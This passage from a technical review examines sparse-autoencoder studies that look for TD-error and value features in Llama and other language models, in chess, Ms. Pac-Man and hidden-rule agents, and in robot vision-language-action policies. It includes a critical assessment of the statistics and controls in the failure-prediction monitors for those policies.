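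Q-learning's advantage over the myopic model is statistically reliable (p = 0.001 in a paired test over the runs) but small. On average, Q-learning gave each choice a probability about 2–3% higher. The whole advantage should come from the opening choices, because the two models learn in the same way on the final choice. Opening choices never earn points directly, so the myopic model values Left and Right equally and can't predict which one Llama will choose. The result shows that later rewards influence Llama's opening choices, but many methods other than Q-learning would also produce this influence.

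A reviewer suggested one such method, which stores the best episode so far and favours the actions taken in it. Demircan and colleagues called it the Look-up model and found that Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had reported the published version's main figures in a preprint with the same title, but without the Look-up model or any language model outside the Llama family.

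### The search through 80 layers

The team recorded Llama's residual stream at the word "pick", just before each choice, to look for the TD error. They added two versions of the game in which the rewards, or the effects of the opening choice, changed halfway through a run. These changes cause large TD errors, which should make features that track the errors easier to find. For each of Llama's 80 layers, they trained a separate ReLU autoencoder with 16,384 features on 18,000 residual stream vectors. They then correlated every feature with the values and errors of a Q-learning agent that was given the same moves and rewards.

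Features that follow Q-values and TD errors emerged gradually over the layers. The feature that best matched the TD error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. In the runs the paper plots, its activation jumped when the rules of the game changed, much as the TD error did.

The team next interfered with that feature while Llama played. Before each choice, they replaced the activations in layer 34 with the SAE's reconstruction and set the feature to zero. Llama earned fewer points, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Its choices did not look less like Q-learning when the team zeroed the feature in the same layer with the lowest correlation to the TD error. When the team multiplied the TD feature by −10 instead of zeroing it, the features in later layers followed Q-values and TD errors much less closely.

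The preprint describes this last intervention as clamping the feature, which would fix it at −10 on every choice. The published version reports the same results but calls the intervention scaling, which leaves the feature at zero wherever it was already zero.

### The grid world

In the other reward task, Llama only had to predict other agents' next moves. Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal on a 5 × 5 grid. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every other step. The prompt listed each agent's positions, moves and points.

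Llama's predictions improved as the record grew, and they were better with the true rewards than with random ones. But much of the information was in the moves. Removing the rewards from the prompt made no difference while the agents were exploring, and later it lowered the probability Llama gave to the correct move by less than 0.1. Swapping plus and minus signs did even less harm.

The features matched the TD error better here than in the Two-Step Task. The team chose four from different layers, all from layer 40 onwards, with correlations of at least 0.75. Setting these four to zero made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while zeroing the least correlated features in the same layers had little effect.

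On this grid, the Look-up model predicted the moves about as well as Llama did. The published version therefore adds a 7 × 7 grid with a random starting position in each episode. On that grid, the Look-up model stayed near chance, while Llama still learned. Llama's features also followed Q-values more closely than they followed the Look-up model's values, by a wider margin than on the small grid. Demircan and colleagues take this as evidence that Llama does TD learning.

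It rules out simple look-up, but not every alternative. The prompt gives coordinates such as "You are at 0, 1", so a model could infer where episodes end and predict moves in that direction from any starting point. A feature for the distance to the goal would then look like a Q-value, because with a discount near 1, as in this study, the best Q-value at a distance of d steps is about 2 − d. To separate the two, researchers could add walls or squares with penalties, so that the shortest route is no longer the best.

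### A graph without rewards

TD learning can also predict which states will come up, without any rewards. The successor representation is a table with one row and one column per state. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ when starting from s, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the state at step t is s′ and 0 otherwise. If two states A and B alternate for ever and γ is 0.5, then M(A, A) = 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … ≈ 1.33 and M(A, B) = 0.5 + 0.125 + … ≈ 0.67. An agent can learn the table from errors of the familiar form, one for each column s′:

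δ(s′) = 1(sₜ = s′) + γ M(sₜ₊₁, s′) − M(sₜ, s′)

Demircan and colleagues gave Llama sequences of 401 words produced by a random walk on a graph. The graph had 15 nodes in three tightly connected communities, and each node was an ordinary word such as "cake" or "horse". Every node had four neighbours, so the highest expected accuracy in predicting the next word was 25%. Llama reached 24.3%. Its activations also came to reflect the communities, and from about layer 20 a linear classifier could identify the nodes that linked one community to another.

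Counting how often each word follows each other word is enough to predict the next word, so the team compared the features with both the successor representation and a table of such counts. The best correlations were 0.62 for the successor representation and 0.49 for the counts. The difference was larger for the learning signals, with 0.60 for the TD error and 0.18 for surprise, which measures how unlikely each transition was according to the counts. Centered kernel alignment, which compares whole sets of activations without an SAE, gave the same ranking.

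This is good evidence that Llama represents more than the immediate neighbours of a word. It is weaker evidence of how Llama learned the structure, because the successor representation can be calculated directly from the transition probabilities: M = (I − γT)⁻¹, where T is the table of probabilities and I is the identity matrix. A model could count transitions and combine them over several steps without computing an error.

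The TD error has another weakness as a target. If the learner starts with M at zero, δ(s′) is at first close to 1 whenever the walk is at s′ and 0 otherwise. Early in the run, a feature that only recognises the word "cake" would match the error for the "cake" node.

Zeroing the best error feature, which is in layer 64, lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Guessing among the 15 words would score 6.7%, so the model kept most of what it had learned. The ablation distorted the layout of the communities in the next layer and made later features match the successor representation less closely. Features that track the TD error recovered within a few layers. The paper reports no control ablation for this task.

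### How specific the correlations are

In the Two-Step Task, the search covered 80 × 16,384 features, or about 1.3 million, but only a few dozen in each layer varied at all, so there were far fewer candidates in practice. Demircan and colleagues don't describe testing the selected features on a separate set of runs, so 0.58 is probably somewhat too high. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation. Even among 1.3 million unrelated features, the best would reach 0.58 only if the data were equivalent to no more than about 85 independent examples, and the team had 100 runs of each version.

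A more serious worry is that the feature may follow something related to the TD error rather than the TD error itself. A correlation of 0.58 leaves two thirds of the feature's variance unexplained, and other quantities could explain much of it.

The Q-learning error can closely track the last reward. Suppose an action always earns 10 points, its Q-value starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1, as in the study. The error is 10 the first time and 9 the second, and after ten visits it is still about 3.5, so for much of a 30-episode run the error is a shrinking fraction of the reward. The paper also compares features with the myopic model's errors, which correlate with some of them too. But the two models' errors are identical on every final choice, so they can be distinguished only on the opening choices. For this task, the paper reports no comparison with the last reward itself, or with the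 size of the error regardless of whether the outcome was better or worse than expected.

The features might instead track position in the prompt, because TD errors shrink as an agent learns. The versions of the Two-Step Task in which the rules change partly control for this, since position alone would not make a feature jump at the change. The grid world has no such change, and there the team also averaged the TD error over the whole history up to that point, which smooths out the jumps that would distinguish it from a gradual trend.

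Textbook Q-learning computes an error for one step at a time. Demircan and colleagues reasoned that Llama can see many past steps at once, so in the Two-Step Task they averaged the error over the last four. They chose four partly because it fitted the choices and the activations well, so they had tuned the averaged error to the data before reporting how well the features matched that error.

They also repeated most of the analyses, but not the ablations, on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The correlations were similar to Llama's in all three tasks, but both models played the Two-Step Task worse than Llama, and Q-learning described their choices less well. If features match the TD error about equally well in models that learn the game poorly, the match is weak evidence that a model learns by TD errors. The features may reflect quantities used to compute the error, such as recent rewards, which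 any model that reads the prompt would represent.

A stricter test would fit a regression that predicts the feature from the TD error, the last reward, the size of the surprise and the step number together, and test it on new runs. If the TD error still improved the prediction, the case would be much stronger. A linear probe for the TD error on the raw activations would show whether the SAE was needed. Demircan and colleagues argue against searching the 8,192 raw coordinates one by one because of the number of comparisons, but a probe trained on some runs and tested on others avoids that problem.

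### The choice of control feature

The ablations provide causal evidence, which doesn't depend on the match being exact. Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction can itself harm a model, but the team did this in the control condition too, so reconstruction alone can't explain the difference between the conditions.

The least correlated feature is a poor control because it may fire rarely or weakly, in which case setting it to zero changes almost nothing. A fairer control would fire about as often and as strongly as the TD feature, and removing it would change the activations by about as much. Several such features would give a range for comparison. The most informative control would be a feature that follows the last reward but not the TD error, because it would test whether following the last reward is enough to explain the effect.

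"Lowest correlation" could also mean the most negative correlation. A feature with that correlation might fire when the outcome is worse than expected, which would make it part of the signal under study.

Multiplying a feature by −10 is a more violent intervention. Since the feature is never negative in normal use, this pushes the activations in a direction the SAE never uses for it, and by ten times the usual distance. The later features may then follow Q-values less closely because the computation depends on the TD error, or because later layers and their SAEs receive activations unlike any they have seen. The paper reports no similar scaling of a control feature. (The general limits of ablation come up later, with other interventions.)

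### Signed errors and features that cannot be negative

A TD error can be negative, but a ReLU feature cannot fall below zero. In the opening example, the errors were 1.6 and −3. An SAE feature that follows the error in the simplest way would be 1.6 on the first step and 0 on the second, the same value it would have if the error were zero. The SAE could represent negative errors with a second feature pointing the opposite way, which would be 0 on the first step and 3 on the second. Alternatively, a single feature could have a positive value when the error is zero and rise or fall with the error, but the sparsity penalty discourages features that are always on.

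Correlation does not show which of these has happened. If errors follow a normal distribution around zero, a feature that equals the error when the error is positive and is zero when it is negative still has a correlation of 0.86 with the error. Demircan and colleagues rescale both the feature and the error in their plots, which hides where zero lies, so the plots do not show which has happened either. Computing the correlation separately for positive and negative errors would show whether the feature tracks both.

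*AbsTopK*, whose probing results were discussed earlier, proposes an autoencoder whose features can be positive or negative. It observes that the usual encoders solve a small optimisation problem. Given a list u of values before the cut-off, TopK finds the closest list z that has at most k non-zero entries and no negative ones. AbsTopK allows negative entries, so it keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. For u = (3, −5, 1, 0.5) and k = 2, TopK returns (3, 0, 1, 0) and AbsTopK returns (3, −5, 0, 0).

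In one example from the paper, a single feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. On four language models with up to 4 billion parameters, AbsTopK autoencoders mostly had lower reconstruction errors than TopK and JumpReLU ones at the same sparsity. These experiments did not involve TD errors, but the method seems well suited to them because they can be positive or negative.

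A two-sided feature isn't always an improvement. In the toy models of superposition, a network stored pairs of unrelated concepts in opposite directions to save space. An AbsTopK feature along such a line would combine the two concepts. Llama might also handle good and bad surprises separately, in which case two one-sided features would describe it better. With an ordinary SAE, researchers can look for the error in the difference between two features with opposite directions, but they have to search many more combinations.

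### Autoencoders trained on a single task

The SAEs in this study were trained on data with very little variety. All 18,000 vectors for the Two-Step Task came from the same word in versions of one short game. Little changes from one vector to the next except the current state, the past moves, the points and the length of the prompt. An SAE has to encode these quantities and their combinations to reconstruct the vectors, so unsurprisingly some features resemble variables from reinforcement learning.

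An SAE trained on one task can learn features that an SAE trained on general text might miss. For example, the general SAE might have no feature for prediction errors in a points game, even if the model represents them well. But a task-specific feature only shows what distinguishes moments within the game. In ordinary text, the same direction might be active for any good news, or for numbers.

The results also don't show that Llama uses one error signal for all three tasks. Demircan and colleagues trained separate SAEs for each task, and the features they zeroed were in different layers. They acknowledge that their SAEs are unsuitable for arbitrary tasks, and suggest training on many kinds of reinforcement learning problem or finetuning general-purpose SAEs. An easier check would be to test whether the direction found in layer 34 also follows TD errors in the grid world, without refitting.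 If it did, the claim of a general mechanism would be far more convincing.

### Ways a transformer could learn from rewards

Transformers can do TD learning, at least in principle. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that reads a list of transitions and rewards and predicts the value of a state. It proves that one of the best possible weight settings for this training task makes each layer do one round of TD updates on the whole list. Suppose state A leads to state B without a reward, B ends the episode with a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. If all values start at zero, such a network would give B a value of 1 in the first layer and A a value of 0.9 in the second. Under the paper's assumptions, the prediction approaches the true value as the number of layers grows.

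The proof concerns a network trained to predict values, with a simpler form of attention than Llama's, so it does not show that ordinary language models work this way. In this construction the errors shrink from one layer to the next, which researchers could also look for in language models. Demircan and colleagues compared features with errors that change from one step of the game to the next, so a model could do TD learning across its layers and still match their target poorly.

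A model could also learn from rewards without keeping values, by looking back at earlier attempts that worked. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) examined the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, the components that let a token draw on earlier ones. For each of 100 creative writing questions, the prompt contained five earlier attempts, each with a reward set at random to 1 or 10. Of the model's 4,096 heads, 597 responded significantly to the rewards, with 249 attending more to high-reward attempts and 348 attending more to low-reward ones. Without a correction for multiple tests, only about 205 heads would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Because the rewards were random, the quality of the attempts cannot explain the difference in attention.

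### Value signals in newer models

More recent work has found signals of expected success in language models without using SAEs. *The Value Axis* (2026) derives one from 300 conversations, written by Claude Opus 4.6, in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs. The user answers each attempt with +1 or −1. The model finds the rule between the second and sixth paragraph and always succeeds afterward. The value axis is the average activation after this point minus the average before it. Projections onto this axis can be positive or negative, which avoids the problem of signs. But the tokens after the discovery also come later in the conversation and follow more positive feedback, and the axis may partly reflect either difference.

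A similar signal can help with training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a small probe to predict the average reward that a verifier would give the model's answers to a prompt, based on the model's activations and its uncertainty about each token. Reinforcement learning often needs such a prediction as a baseline, to tell whether an answer did better than expected. Using the probe avoids the need for a separate value model as large as the language model.

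The closest recent counterpart to Demircan and colleagues' study is by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026). In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, they look for values and TD errors in single coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. Most of their experiments use Qwen-2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The prompts contain no rewards, and the value of a partly written solution is the chance that the model will reach the correct answer.

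They trained a small non-linear probe to predict this value, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The AUC stayed roughly stable with less than 1% of the coordinates left, which they called value neurons. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons predicted success from the question alone with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on all coordinates. Predicting from the length of the question, which requires no access to the model, gave an AUC of 0.62 and beat the value neurons on both benchmarks for the smallest model.

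To estimate TD errors, Xu and colleagues split each solution into paragraphs and had the model complete it several times from the end of each paragraph. The share of correct completions estimates the value at that point, and the change in value from one paragraph to the next gives the error. This target improves on the one in the Llama study because it measures the model's actual chance of success without assuming a learning algorithm. Again, a probe could track the errors using a small set of coordinates. Raw coordinates can be negative, and in the published examples one of them peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

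However, Xu and colleagues trained and tested this probe only on paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3. With as many gains as losses, a probe that only distinguished good paragraphs from bad ones, regardless of the size of the change, would already have a rank correlation of 0.87 with the error.

In their ablations, zeroing the top 1% of value neurons in a single early layer of a 7B model cut its accuracy on math problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random coordinates lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on average. In layer 2, the only layer for which they report this test, the ablation barely affected factual recall, which suggests that it did not simply break the model. But a math solution has many more tokens than a factual answer, so small errors have more chances to accumulate.

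Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and warn that the selected neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large values. This is a real possibility, since Delisle and Tan found that a few enormous values account for nearly all the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, from which the 7B version was trained. Zeroing those coordinates could ruin a long calculation even if they have nothing to do with reward.

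## Features in game-playing agents and robot policies

Unlike Llama in the Two-Step Task, game-playing agents and robot policies are trained on the tasks they perform. Some of these agents learned from rewards, including a chess program, a Ms. Pac-Man player and a small transformer that plays a sorting game. The robot policies discussed here learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so their features can't show what reinforcement learning does to a network. But researchers look for these features in much the same way as in game-playing agents and run into the same statistical problems.

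### Better and worse lines of play in chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It learned through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the network plays against a copy of itself. The network learned to predict the results of these games and the moves preferred by a tree search through possible continuations. The transformers trained on game transcripts, by contrast, learned only to predict recorded moves.

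A plan unfolds over several moves, so a single position may not reveal it. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, therefore compared two continuations of the same position. The better line follows the moves that the network's own outputs rate highest, and the worse line samples from the other moves. The SAE encodes the activations for the starting position together with those for a later position on one of the lines. Its features come in two groups, common features c and differentiating features d, and training adds this penalty for each pair of lines:

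Σᵢ |cᵢ⁺ − cᵢ⁻| + Σⱼ dⱼ⁺ dⱼ⁻

The plus sign marks the better line and the minus sign the worse. The left sum is zero when the common features have the same values on both lines. The right sum is zero when no differentiating feature is active on both. A differentiating feature with values of 3 on one line and 2 on the other adds 6 to this sum, while one with values of 3 and 0 adds nothing. The features in c should therefore represent what the lines share, including the starting position, and those in d should represent how the lines differ.

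Poupart trained the SAE on lines from 200,000 positions and tested it on lines from 20,000 others. The SAE had 2,048 features, with about 73 active at a time. He judged the features mainly by looking at the boards that activated them most strongly, and presented hand-picked examples. One feature seemed to respond to the safety of pieces and another to threats by a rook.

The numerical check was much less encouraging. A linear probe used the features to classify positions as coming from the better or the worse line. Its F1 score was 0.57 with the differentiating features, 0.54 with the common ones and 0.58 with both, while guessing would give about 0.5. Poupart writes that the common features did better, but his table shows the reverse. The SAE encodes each square separately, and one square may hold little information about the quality of a line, which could partly explain the low scores.

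A feature can also satisfy the penalty without representing a plan. The two lines of play lead to different positions, so detecting a knight on a certain square can be enough. Poupart found features that fired mostly on a single square, and others that fired only on one line of play, like entries in a look-up table.

### Dead features in a Ms. Pac-Man player

As a high-school student in the MIT PRIMES research programme, Coleman DuPlessie studied a deep Q-network, which outputs a Q-value for every action and learns from temporal difference errors. The results come from two sets of conference slides, which give few details. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* (2024), DuPlessie trained a TopK SAE with 2,048 features on the last 512 neurons of a small network that played Ms. Pac-Man.

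In a standard deep Q-network, the Q-values are a linear function of the last hidden layer, so researchers can calculate which moves a feature in that layer encourages. An active feature with value f and direction d adds f (w_a · d) to the Q-value of action a, where w_a holds the output weights for that action. DuPlessie summarised one feature as advice for when Ms. Pac-Man is heading for the bottom-left power-up: don't turn around, but maybe move up. Another feature fired when Ms. Pac-Man was already dead and no move could matter.

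Almost 80% of the features were dead (they never fired), which left about 400 live ones. That is fewer than the 512 neurons, so the SAE provided no evidence of superposition.

DuPlessie then trained SAEs on 24 Q-networks in *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025). The best players had between 400 and 550 live features, and networks with more live features played worse. The fit explained 33% of the variance (p = 0.015), which is consistent with a curve with two fitted terms, such as a parabola. DuPlessie suggests that the game may need only about 400 features, that the network may avoid superposition, or that the SAEs may generalise badly. Dead features are also a common problem when training SAEs on language models, and Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had a similar share of dead features. Training several SAEs on the same Q-network would show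 how much the number of live features depends on the SAE rather than the Q-network.

### A game with two hidden rules

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used the Game of Hidden Rules, in which an agent sorts objects into four buckets and is told only whether each move is accepted. Each episode in their version uses one of two rules. Circles belong in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other, and the other shapes' buckets also differ, so a single move is enough to reveal which rule applies. The agent is a six-layer transformer. It first learned to imitate a script's moves, then trained with advantage actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that favours actions whose results were better than predicted. After training, it often tried one rule first and switched if the game rejected the move.

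The SAE's loss has an unusual third term:

‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σⱼ zⱼ + 0.1 ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

Here h is the agent's activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and z is the list of feature values. The vector ℓ holds the agent's scores (logits) for its possible actions, and G is a linear readout trained along with the SAE. The auxiliary loss trains the features to predict the agent's actions.

Tan and colleagues measured how well a feature j matches a concept c, such as "the agent chose bucket 2", by its precision, P(c | zⱼ > 0). This is the fraction of the feature's firings on which the concept is true. For each concept, they took all the features with a precision of at least 0.8 and computed their recall, the fraction of the concept's occurrences on which at least one of these features fired. Recall was 1.00 for buckets and 0.79 for shapes, over 10,000 decisions not used to train the SAE.

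These recall scores overstate how well the features work, because false alarms add up when features are combined. Suppose ten features all fire on the same eight correct decisions, and each also fires on two wrong decisions that no other feature fires on. Each feature has a precision of 0.8, but the group's precision is only 8/28, or 0.29. In the study, the whole group's precision was 0.51 for buckets and 0.72 for shapes.

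Rare features can also inflate recall. The SAE had at least 8,720 features. If that many features each fired on one random decision out of 10,000, every feature that fired in a given bucket would have a precision of 1 for it, and together these features would cover about 58% of the bucket's decisions. Real features mostly fire more often, but the example shows why a minimum number of firings matters. The study also doesn't describe measuring recall on episodes other than those used to choose the features.

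A perfect match between the bucket features and the agent's actions would prove little, because even an agent that had learned nothing about the rules could produce one. The agent computes its choice of bucket from the activations that the SAE encodes, so the choice must be recoverable from them, and the auxiliary loss trains the SAE to preserve it. Tan and colleagues do not report results for an SAE trained without the auxiliary loss, a comparison with raw activations, or an ablation.

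A feature for the rule itself would have to be active for all four shapes whenever the agent is following that rule, but the summary scores cover only shapes and buckets. One example feature comes closer, firing at the start of episodes when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. These moves succeed about half the time, as expected of a guess. To test whether the feature represents a guess, researchers could compare its activity on these moves with its activity on the same move after the game has confirmed the rule. They could also train an SAE on a copy of the agent from before reinforcement learning, to see which features that training added.

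### Robot policies and the events in their movements

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then train it to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, represents each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. Another policy, π0.5, has a vision-language backbone and a smaller network called the action expert, which produces a short sequence of continuous movements.

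Game-playing agents and robot policies output actions rather than text, so researchers can't label a feature by reading the passages on which it fires. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) look for events in the robot's movements instead. They used four suites of ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm moves household objects.

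1. They recorded 50 episodes per task and trained separate SAEs for each suite and layer. The OpenVLA SAEs had 32,768 features, and the π0.5 SAEs had 2,048 for the backbone and 1,024 for the action expert.
2. They reduced the path of the robot's hand to the fewest points that still reproduce it closely when joined by straight lines. These points, about four to seven per episode, mark moments when the movement changes.
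3. They grouped the points within each task by camera image, hand position and gripper state, and progress through the episode, and kept the groups that appeared in at least half of the task's episodes.
4. They scored each feature on how its value changes within five steps of such a point, comparing it with a brief peak, a rise and a drop.

A feature's average level doesn't affect its score. A feature that stays at 3 throughout scores 0, while one that jumps from 0 to 3 at the event scores about 5. Because the events come from the movement alone, the SAE can't influence which events it is scored on. But the method misses events that don't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping.

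To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero in OpenVLA's layer 31. The policy normally succeeded in 68.0% of episodes. Zeroing each of the five features with the highest event scores lowered this to 48.8% on average, compared with 63.5% for the features that were most active overall and 68.7% for random ones. Features with high event scores therefore mattered more to the policy than their overall activity would suggest. But in a separate test, zeroing a feature chosen for an event in one task lowered success almost as much on a different task (17.3 points) as on the original one (17.8 points).

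In the action expert of π0.5, zeroing a single high-scoring feature often reduced success to nearly zero, whichever of the three rankings had selected it. Jin and colleagues also weakened a feature by 40% and compared the effect with that of equally large changes in other directions. Weakening the feature lowered success from 99.0% to 77.0%, while changing a direction found by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, lowered it to 79.5%.

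Replacing OpenVLA's activations with their SAE reconstructions cut its success rate to 34.8% at layer 31 and to almost zero at three earlier layers, although the SAEs explained 91% to 99.9% of the variance. Jin and colleagues attribute this to small errors that cause wrong action tokens and accumulate over an episode. Massive activations could also contribute, because they can hide a poor reconstruction.

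### Names for features without text

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, label features by choosing from a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the state of the scene, such as an object in the gripper, and others the policy's next action. The simulator or automatic measurements determine when each concept is true. A feature gets a name only if it passes these tests:

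- the concept is true on at least 90% of the occasions when the feature fires;
- the feature fires on at least 5% of the occasions when the concept is true;
- it fires at least 50 times.

The name must then pass again on episodes that were not used to train the SAE or choose the name. The feature must fire in at least five of these episodes, with no more than half of its firings in any one episode. This guards against the rare features that could inflate recall in the hidden-rules study.

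For each of three LIBERO suites, the team trained a 16,384-feature SAE on OpenVLA, using nine tasks with 12 starting arrangements each. The team then tested the feature names on eight new arrangements and on a tenth task left out of training. Some names for states and some for actions held even on the tenth task. Under the same rules, raw coordinates, random directions and an SAE trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no valid names.

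The failure of raw coordinates is weak evidence for SAEs, because a single coordinate is a poor detector even when the information is easy to decode. On a physical robot running π0.5, linear probes detected the concepts with a median AUC of at least 0.99, including concepts that no feature was named after. The minimum recall for naming a feature is also low, at 5%, so a feature could miss 19 out of 20 grasps and still be named "grasp".

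A feature can also have the opposite effect to the one its name suggests. When Ahmed and colleagues fixed a feature named "move along +x" in π0.5's action expert at a high value, the share of movements in that direction fell from 36% to 6%. With random features, the share was 48%. Supervised probes for the same movement also had the opposite effect, so the problem is not specific to the SAE. A direction that predicts an action does not necessarily produce it. In OpenVLA, though, fixing a feature at a high value produced the named movement for 12 of 14 movement concepts.

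Another option is to have a vision-language model describe video clips. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, selected clips in which a feature's activation rose and stayed high, and tested the descriptions on other clips. A model that saw only the description predicted the feature's activation with an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for a description of some other feature. The results were uneven, and for a feature described as an open gripper approaching a moka pot, the AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing.

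### Predicting that a robot will fail

Rogers and colleagues also used features to predict failure early enough to prevent it. They ran OpenVLA 50 times on each of LIBERO's ten longer tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 episodes. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on layer 0, averaging the activations over the image tokens. For each time step, they fitted a logistic regression on the average of the last 40 steps. On 95 held-out episodes, the AUC was 0.81 with SAE features and 0.80 with raw activations.

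The researchers also estimated when each failure became unavoidable. They restarted the simulator from several moments in each failed episode and let the policy try four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. They defined the point of no return as the earliest moment from which all four attempts failed, provided that all attempts from every later tested moment failed too. Four attempts give only a rough estimate, since a policy with a 25% chance of success will fail all four about 32% of the time. Before this point, the AUC was 0.71 for SAE features and 0.65 for raw activations, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. At the strictest alarm setting, alarms based on the SAE features came in time for 33% of failures and went off falsely in 14% of successful episodes.

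The SAE's training data included all 500 episodes, so the 95 episodes were held out only from the classifier. The SAE was not trained on the outcomes, but it had learned to reconstruct those 95 episodes and might do worse on new ones. The raw activations had no such advantage, so even the tie is slightly uncertain.

For the simulated policies, Ahmed and colleagues kept the test episodes out of the SAE's training as well. Their monitor tracks which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. The baseline monitor uses the full activation. The table gives the AUC for detecting failed episodes. LingBot-VLA is another policy with an action expert.

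| Policy and task | Raw activations | Named SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial suite | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object suite | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, Goal suite | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

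The features mostly perform about as well as the raw activations. On the simulated π0.5 tasks, the features caught 99% of failures and the raw activations 95%, with false alarms in 3% and 6% of successes. With 77 failures and 88 successes, each difference is about three episodes. Combining three kinds of classifier raised the AUC on OpenVLA's Object and Goal suites to 0.93 and 0.97, but the team reports this variant only for the features. On the real robot, the features did no better than raw activations in the main comparison, even though the SAE had apparently trained on 31 of the 41 attempts used to score the monitor.

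Jin and colleagues found that probes predicted OpenVLA's success less accurately from SAE features than from raw activations on all four suites. With activations averaged over a whole episode, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures) ranged across suites from 0.89 to 0.98 for raw activations and from 0.79 to 0.93 for SAE features. These features came from the layer-31 SAE whose reconstructions halved the policy's success, so the SAE had evidently lost information that the policy needs.

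Named features could still be more useful than raw activations if they explained what went wrong. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model diagnose 48 OpenVLA failures from the record of active features. The model identified the right type of failure in 15 cases, and a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right.

### Time, task and repeated scenes

In LIBERO, a successful episode ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed one runs until the time limit. Any feature that tracks time will therefore appear to predict failure. Suppose successes take 260 steps and failures 520, with equal numbers of each. Ranking the pooled frames by step number alone then predicts failure with an AUC of 0.75.

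Rogers and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each step, but calculated their AUC of 0.81 on frames pooled from all steps. The classifiers for late steps were trained almost entirely on failures, so they presumably predict failure for nearly every frame, which raises the pooled AUC. Within narrower ranges of steps, the AUC was lower, at 0.68 for the first 80 steps and 0.75 for steps 240 to 319.

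The features could also predict outcomes by identifying the task, since the scenes look different and OpenVLA's success rate on these ten tasks ranged from 12% to 80%. Over the 500 episodes, a predictor based only on each task's success rate would have an AUC of about 0.70, roughly what the features achieved in the first 80 steps and before the point of no return. Layer 0 is also so close to the camera image that its features may reflect the visible scene more than anything the policy has computed. Comparisons within a single task, and with an image-only classifier, would help separate these possibilities.

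The same problem affects individual features. For each feature, Rogers and colleagues took the 30 episodes with the highest activation. For one feature, 29 of these episodes ended in failure, and the choice of task can't easily explain this because they came from four different tasks. Three other features had the same failure rate, but their episodes all came from the moka pot task, where OpenVLA failed 44 times out of 50. A random selection of 30 of those 50 episodes would include at least 29 failures about 3% of the time, so a search through 2,048 features could easily find a few such features by chance.

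Ahmed and colleagues controlled for time more directly. They compared their monitor with a rule that raises an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. On OpenVLA and the simulated π0.5, the rule reacted 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while the monitor reacted after 10 to 28, so the monitor was doing more than measuring time. For LingBot-VLA, they scored only the opening frames, where length carries no information, but many failures happened later and could not be detected from those frames.

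Robot data also contain few distinct scenes. In an SAE with thousands of features, some can end up representing single episodes, much as some features in Poupart's SAE represented single lines of play. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) call these features memorized, and distinguish them from reactive features, which respond to the current situation across many episodes, and predictive features, which carry information about later states or actions. They classify features by measures such as the share of episodes in which a feature fires, how often it switches on and how long it stays on. According to Ahmed and colleagues, earlier work by Swann and others classed at most one in ten features of VLA policies as general, and fewer than one in 200 for OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these low shares to training the SAE on the average of all tokens in a frame, and argue that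 encoding each token separately yields a much larger number of general features.

The small number of episodes also limits precision, however many frames they contain. With 95 held-out episodes, an AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.09. On the real robot, Ahmed and colleagues had only 19 attempts at one task and 22 at the other, and the confidence intervals for their main monitors included chance performance.

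## Features in reward models and in reward hacking

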